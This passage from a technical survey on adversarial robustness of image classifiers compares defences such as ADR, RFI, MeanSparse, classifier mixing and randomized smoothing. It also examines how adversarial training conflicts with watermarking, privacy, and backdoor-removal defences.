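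1. The teacher predicts class probabilities. Dividing its scores by a temperature of about 2 makes them less confident.
2. If the teacher prefers a wrong class, ADR reduces the teacher's share λ by the gap between that class and the true one.
3. The target is λ times the teacher's probabilities plus (1 − λ) times the hard label.

Suppose λ is 0.7, and the teacher gives a cat image a probability of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog". The gap is 0.2, so λ falls by 0.2 to 0.5. The target for "cat" is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.65, and the target for "dog" is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true class always has the highest probability in the target. On CIFAR-10, λ starts at 0.7 and rises to 0.95 as the teacher improves.

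Wu combined all three additions on ResNet-18. These are the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack:

| Addition | Plain: clean / robust | TRADES: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% / 48.81% | 82.95% / 50.10% |
| Weight averaging | 83.71% / 49.93% | 81.77% / 51.10% |
| Softened labels | 82.41% / 50.38% | 83.40% / 51.02% |
| Averaging and AWP | 82.91% / 50.72% | 81.48% / 51.25% |
| Averaging and softened labels | 82.89% / 50.85% | 82.69% / 51.28% |
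| All three | 83.26% / 51.18% | 80.84% / 50.59% |

For plain adversarial training, weight averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points and softened labels raised it by 1.6, but using both raised it by 2.0, less than the 2.7 their separate gains add up to. Adding adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to both brought the gain to 2.4. For TRADES, the best pair of additions gained 1.2 points, and adding AWP to that pair reduced the gain to 0.5 and lowered clean accuracy by almost two points.

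Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Robust accuracy under PGD had a standard deviation of 0.18 points across five runs of plain adversarial training. The 0.7-point drop with all three additions is probably too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three best TRADES results is uncertain.

Wu's explanation is that TRADES already trains on soft targets, the network's own predictions on clean inputs, so softened labels add less, while the weight-smoothing methods smooth the network further. The gains didn't level off in this way on harder datasets. Using all three additions together raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 24.71% to 27.63% on CIFAR-100 and from 17.35% to 19.48% on Tiny ImageNet, although softened labels alone reached 19.17% on Tiny ImageNet.

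In these results, TRADES leads plain adversarial training by 1.3 points of robust accuracy when neither method has additions, but by only 0.1 points when each uses its best combination.

### Projecting features onto robust directions

*Robust Feature Inference* (RFI; Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) changes a network after training. The last layer of a classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. RFI removes the directions in feature space that contribute little to any class score but that an attacker can still exploit.

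The method computes the covariance matrix of the features over the training images and finds its eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. For a class c with weights β_c, each direction gets the score

s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ(β_c · uᵢ)²

RFI keeps the K highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer's weights. It does this once, so classification takes no longer than before.

For example, suppose a class has weights of 1 and 2 on two uncorrelated features with average squares of 4 and 0.01. The features' scores are 4 and 0.04. If an attacker can shift each feature by 0.2, the class score can fall by up to 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6. Removing the second feature reduces this maximum to 0.2 and loses little information, because that feature typically contributes only about 0.2 to the class score, while the first contributes about 2.

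The supporting theorem maximises a lower bound on robustness in a regression model, so it motivates the method but doesn't guarantee a gain for a deep classifier. In the designers' own tests, RFI raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES ResNet-18 against 40-step PGD from 51.9% to 53.5% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.5 points. On the robust self-training network of Carmon and colleagues, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72%, or to 61.02% with the best K, and clean accuracy fell by 0.09 points.

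Accuracy under AutoAttack can't exceed accuracy under any one of its component attacks, but Singh and colleagues report 60.72% under AutoAttack and 60.21% under FAB alone. The individual attacks may have used different settings. If the FAB result is correct, the gain is 0.7 points instead of 1.2. An independent test would help settle which figure is right.

The transfer tests are more reassuring. The RFI version had 54.3% accuracy against perturbations computed on the TRADES network and about 53.5% against perturbations computed on the RFI version itself. The direct attack was stronger, as it should be when gradients are informative.

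### Removing small feature variations

MeanSparse, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues proposed in 2024, also changes a finished network. It adds an operator before the activation functions. This operator replaces a feature value with its training-set mean whenever the two are close. If a feature has a mean of 0 and the threshold is 0.2, values of 0.05 and 0.15 both become 0, while 0.5 stays as it is. An attacker who moves the value from 0.05 to 0.15 therefore doesn't change the operator's output.

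As with rounding, though, values near the threshold can jump. If an attacker moves the feature from 0.15 to 0.25, the output changes from 0 to 0.25, which is more than the attacker's shift of 0.1. The net benefit therefore has to be measured by experiment. The operator's exact gradient is zero near the mean, so a convincing test needs an attack such as BPDA.

MeanSparse raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The resulting network is the most robust in Bunzel's collection. On CIFAR-100, the increase was from 42.67% to 44.78%. Both base networks already used large architectures and synthetic images, so MeanSparse added to the gains from scale and data.

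### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

Classifier mixing aims to recover clean accuracy and accepts a small loss of robustness. It combines the class probabilities of an accurate classifier g and a robust classifier h:

mixture = (1 − α)g + αh

Suppose α is 0.75, and the robust classifier gives a clean cat image 0.35 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog". If the accurate classifier gives 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", the mixture gives 0.51 for "cat" and 0.34 for "dog", so it classifies the image correctly.

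Under attack, the accurate classifier may give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still right if the robust classifier's margin exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is one third for α = 0.75. The margin is the true class's probability minus that of the most probable wrong class. Mixing therefore works best when the robust classifier is confident where it is right and unsure where it is wrong.

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) developed adaptive smoothing, in which an additional network chooses α for each image. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replaced that network in MixedNUTS with a fixed transformation of the robust classifier's scores, which enlarges the margin where that classifier is already confident. Both used the CIFAR-100 network of Wang and colleagues as the robust classifier:

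| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |

Adaptive smoothing gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. MixedNUTS makes fewer errors overall than the robust classifier alone unless more than about 90% of inputs are attacked with the full budget. For adaptive smoothing, the threshold is about 72%.

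The robust accuracy figures warrant more caution than those for a single network, because the attacker has to fool two very different classifiers at once and, in adaptive smoothing, can also target the network that sets α. The designers of both methods therefore built attacks for the whole mixture. Running a second classifier also takes more time and memory per image.

### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

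Randomized smoothing is a certification method, so it gives a proven lower bound. The system classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if this class wins with probability p above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

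For the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, adding noise of 0.1 to each input gives a score with a mean of 1.386 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is therefore 2.772 standard deviations above zero, so p is 0.997 and R is 0.1 × 2.772 = 0.277. This equals the distance to the decision boundary, 1.386 divided by 5. For a deep network, the certificate is usually smaller than the true distance. A computer also has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

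The base network has to classify noisy images well, and networks trained only on clean or adversarial images often don't. Salman and colleagues (2019) therefore adapted adversarial training to smoothing. They attacked the average prediction over several noisy copies of an image, then trained on noisy versions of the attacked image. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed classifier in this way raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, from 43% with noise training alone to 58%.

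Smoothing substantially lowers clean accuracy, because the noise that provides the certificate also hides detail. In Cohen and colleagues' original experiments, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 77% with σ = 0.25 and 47% with σ = 1. Classification is also slow, since certifying a single image can require 100,000 noisy copies of it.

The certified accuracy of 58% is well below the 84.86% accuracy of Wang and colleagues' largest network under AutoAttack at the same budget, but no future attack can lower it. The certificate is for ℓ2 perturbations. To cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At that radius, the method of Salman and colleagues certifies only about a quarter of the test images.

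## Does adversarial training conflict with defences against other threats?

Adversarial training conflicts with some, but not all, defences against other threats. In published tests, adding a watermark to an adversarially trained network made it easier to fool, and pruning a TRADES network to remove a backdoor destroyed much of its robustness. Adversarial training also erased a watermark hidden in the training images and made it easier to tell which images a network was trained on.

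The defences in these tests address three threats:

- **Leaks of training data.** In a membership inference attack, someone works out whether a particular record was in the training set. This could reveal, for example, that a person was once a patient at a certain hospital. Differentially private training limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds noise to each update.
- **Theft.** A thief copies a network or trains an imitation on its answers. To prove ownership, the owner can embed a watermark, a secret behaviour that a copy would share, or take a fingerprint, which compares two finished networks without changing either.
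- **Poisoned data.** An attacker slips altered examples into the training set. This can create a backdoor, so that the network assigns any image with a certain trigger, such as a small white patch, to a class the attacker chose. Defenders can retrain the network on clean data or prune the parts that respond to the trigger.

Adversarial training shapes the same weights as most of these defences. It keeps the network's prediction steady in a region around each training image. This gives each image more influence, which private training limits. Watermarking makes the network memorise isolated exceptions, and pruning may remove weights that robustness depends on.

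### Watermarks and fingerprints

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined plain adversarial training with three ways of proving ownership:

- **A backdoor watermark** teaches the network random labels for 100 images from another dataset, such as road signs for a CIFAR-10 network. A suspect network that gives the same labels is probably a copy.
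- **Radioactive data** carries faint perturbations in 10% of the training images. A network trained on these images has a lower loss on them than on their unmarked versions.
- **Dataset inference** is a fingerprint. It estimates how far images lie from the decision boundary and tests whether a suspect network treats the owner's training images like its own.

The experiments used small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255. Each combination was trained ten times. A pair counted as a conflict if clean or robust accuracy fell by more than 10 points, watermark accuracy fell by more than 30 points, or the loss gap for radioactive data fell below 0.01.

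| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, adversarial training alone | 95% | 69% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy with watermark | 88% | 51% | 65% |
| Robust accuracy with radioactive data | 95% | 69% | 81% |
| Radioactive loss gap, ordinary training | 0.284 | 0.191 | 0.202 |
| Radioactive loss gap, adversarial training | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The backdoor watermark survived adversarial training, with a watermark accuracy of 97% to 99%, but the network's robust accuracy fell by 17 to 18 points on two of the three datasets. With radioactive data, the network stayed robust but the watermark disappeared. The marks in radioactive data resemble adversarial perturbations, which adversarial training teaches the network to ignore.

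The CIFAR-10 robust accuracies are implausibly high. Even the most robust network in Bunzel's collection has only about 75% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, so the attack that left a ResNet-20 with 82% at the larger budget of 10/255 must have been weak. The 17-point drop is still evidence of a conflict, but the true size of the drop is uncertain.

Szyller and Asokan had expected the watermark to suffer as well. They suggest that the network represents the watermark images close to ordinary ones, so the watermark images' random labels help an attacker find a perturbation that causes an error. Training on the watermark images without adversarial perturbations raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 65% to 69%. Using 25 watermark images instead of 100 also raised robust accuracy but weakened the watermark, and the conflict remained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

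Dataset inference, which tests whether a model was stolen, did not conflict with adversarial training on any dataset tested. But it can lead to false accusations. When two networks were trained on separate halves of CIFAR-10, the test wrongly identified one as a stolen copy of the other, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹².

Other fingerprints are less compatible with adversarial training. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) cites work by Lukas and colleagues in which fingerprints made from adversarial examples failed if either the original model or the copy had adversarial training. For watermarks, it also cites Thakkar and colleagues, who avoid the problem by building the watermark from perturbations larger than the perturbation budget used in training.

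Szyller and Asokan did not test TRADES. Its penalty also trains the network to ignore small perturbations, so it would probably erase the mark left by radioactive data too. The effect of a backdoor watermark on TRADES is harder to predict, because the TRADES penalty does not use the watermark's random label.

### Recognising training images

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether robust networks reveal more about their training data. Their basic attack guesses that an image was in the training set if the network gives the image's true class a probability above a threshold. If 80% of training images and 50% of new images exceed the threshold, the attack is right 65% of the time on an even mix of the two, compared with 50% for random guessing.

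A second version of the attack perturbs the image with PGD before reading the probability. A robust network usually stays confident on perturbed training images but often loses confidence on perturbed new ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

The table gives the accuracy of the better attack in each case. Yale Face is a set of portraits of 38 people. The training budget was 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

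| Training | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| Plain adversarial training | 68.8% | 64.5% | 75.7% |
| TRADES | 65.6% | 58.8% | 67.1% |

Models trained with TRADES leaked more information than ordinarily trained models on all three datasets, though only slightly more on Fashion-MNIST. They always leaked less than models trained with plain adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, TRADES made the attacker's advantage over guessing 2.3 times as large, and plain adversarial training made it 3.5 times as large. These are worst-case figures, because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for the attacker.

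The leak seems to come from poor generalisation. The plain CIFAR-10 network had 96.1% robust accuracy on training images and 46.6% on test images. The TRADES network had 76.1% and 46.5%, so it was about as robust on new images but fitted the training images less closely. Using adversarial examples for only half the training images lowered the attack's accuracy on the plain network from 75.7% to 67.2%, and reducing the training budget to 2/255 lowered it to 66.5%.

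A gap as wide as the one between 96% and 47% is also typical of robust overfitting. Early stopping and extra training images should therefore reduce the leak, although Song and colleagues tested neither. Part of TRADES's advantage may come from a shorter training schedule rather than from its loss.

A regulariser that brings the logits of clean and adversarial images closer together reduced the privacy attack's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 64.5% to 51.5%, close to random guessing. It also raised robust accuracy under PGD from 68.1% to 78.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 points. On Yale Face, the privacy attack was still right 63.1% of the time. The method resembles logit pairing, which masked gradients, so its robust accuracy needs a stronger test. The result suggests that robustness and privacy don't have to conflict, but whether the conflict is fundamental remains open.

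The average can also hide large differences between images. A stronger attack by Song and colleagues, which used several perturbed copies of each image, was correct for 90.6% of cat images but only 68.9% of automobile images. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) later argued that averages can seriously understate the risk to individual records, and proposed a risk score for each record.

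VAT was not among the methods tested. It smooths predictions around training images, which could make those images easier to recognise as training data, but it also reduces overfitting, which should make them harder to recognise. The net effect is unknown.

### Adding differential privacy

Private training is the obvious remedy for such leaks, but Szyller and Asokan combined it only with the ownership methods, not with adversarial training. They used a privacy budget of 3, which means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most about 20, apart from a very small chance of a larger change. Private training reduced the accuracy of the backdoor watermark on CIFAR-10 from 97% to 12%, but radioactive data and dataset inference still worked.

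Private training alone also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 38%, and adding adversarial training usually lowers accuracy further. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hayes and colleagues, who found that combining private and adversarial training worsened generalisation. They also cite several methods that build both into one training objective, including one by Bu and colleagues that keeps the privacy guarantee. A workable combination may therefore need a new training method, since running the two standard ones together does not seem to be enough.

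### Backdoors

Robustness to small perturbations doesn't imply resistance to backdoors, and may reduce it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises experiments by Weng and colleagues (2020) and four other groups, which generally found that networks made robust to some adversarial attacks can become more vulnerable to backdoors.

One plausible reason is that a trigger changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it lies far outside the ℓ∞ budget and adversarial training doesn't teach the network to ignore it. In the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, robust training favours a strong feature that small perturbations can't reverse. A white patch that always appears with the same label is such a feature. The backdoor watermark survived adversarial training, which fits this explanation, although that watermark used whole images from another dataset instead of a trigger.

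Later work qualifies this by trying to defend against both threats at once. Duddu and colleagues list two 2023 methods that combine the defences during training, and they consider the defences compatible because both suppress outliers. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proposes another joint method and compares it with TRADES and others. Its adversarial test uses PGD, which can overstate robustness.

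Adding a backdoor defence after adversarial training has worked badly. Duddu and colleagues placed a white 5-by-5-pixel patch on 10% of the training images, then pruned the trained network to remove the backdoor. They used TRADES with β = 6 and measured robust accuracy with several versions of AutoAttack. On their second dataset, UTKFace, the network had to decide from a photograph of a face whether the person was under 30.

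| Defence | Fashion-MNIST: clean / robust | Trigger success | UTKFace: clean / robust | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 86.9% / 76.6% | – | 73.4% / 37.4% | – |
| Pruning alone | 86.5% / – | 66.4% | 65.4% / – | 8.6% |
| TRADES, then pruning | 90.4% / 46.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% |

Pruning a TRADES model to remove a backdoor lowered its robust accuracy by 31 points on Fashion-MNIST and to zero on UTKFace. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor trigger still worked about 80% of the time after pruning. Changing β or the amount of pruning did not help. The suspected cause is that the weights that store the backdoor overlap with those that provide robustness.

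Pruning normally lowers clean accuracy, but here pruning raised it to about the level of an undefended network (91.0% and 80.3%). The pruned networks therefore behaved as if they had lost much of their adversarial training. Independent researchers should test whether other pruning methods have the same effect.

### Predicting which defences conflict

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for rules that predict conflicts. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, propose that overfitting and memorisation explain most side effects of a defence. They measure memorisation of a record as the probability that the network labels the record correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. A defence that increases memorisation should make membership inference easier, as Song and colleagues found for adversarial training.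 Duddu and colleagues used this explanation to predict two untested side effects and report that experiments confirmed both.

In 2024, Duddu and colleagues studied pairs of defences using a procedure called Def\Con. The first step is to check whether both defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training).

1. If they do, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, because this can override the earlier one. It predicts no conflict when the later defence changes only individual records or outputs, or nothing at all.
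2. If they act at different stages, it predicts a conflict only when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. A backdoor watermark followed by backdoor removal is an example.

Def\Con's results matched those of earlier studies for seven of eight pairs of defences, and those of new experiments for 27 of 30. The new experiments counted a pair as a conflict if, on at least one dataset, either defence did worse than it did alone.

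Def\Con was right about 27 of the 30 pairs, but a rule that never predicted a conflict would have got 22 right. It predicted five of the eight conflicts, all of which involved removing backdoors from a network or dataset with a backdoor watermark. It missed the other three, including the one between TRADES and pruning. Tuning the settings later resolved one of the missed conflicts, but not the one between TRADES and pruning.

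Def\Con also gives the wrong reason for one of its seven earlier correct predictions. It predicts that adversarial training conflicts with a backdoor watermark because the training suppresses the watermark. But in the experiments it cites as evidence, by Szyller and Asokan, the watermark survived and robustness fell.

The new experiments combined TRADES with only two other methods, and neither conflicted with it. One explains the network's predictions. The other is a watermark that falsifies 0.2% of the answers the network gives to users, so that a copy trained on those answers learns the errors. Neither method changes the TRADES network's weights, which is probably why they are compatible with it.

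Explanations can't make a network more robust, yet measured robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 79.0% for TRADES with explanations and 76.6% for TRADES alone. Differences of two or three points in these experiments therefore probably mean little.

Duddu and colleagues left out all ten pairs in which both defences act during training, such as adversarial training with differential privacy. Def\Con predicts that each pair will conflict, but modified versions that combine both aims in one objective can sometimes avoid this.

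*Amulet* (2025) provides a Python library for testing how defences affect risks they were not designed to address. According to the paper, the factors behind these side effects have not yet been comprehensively evaluated.
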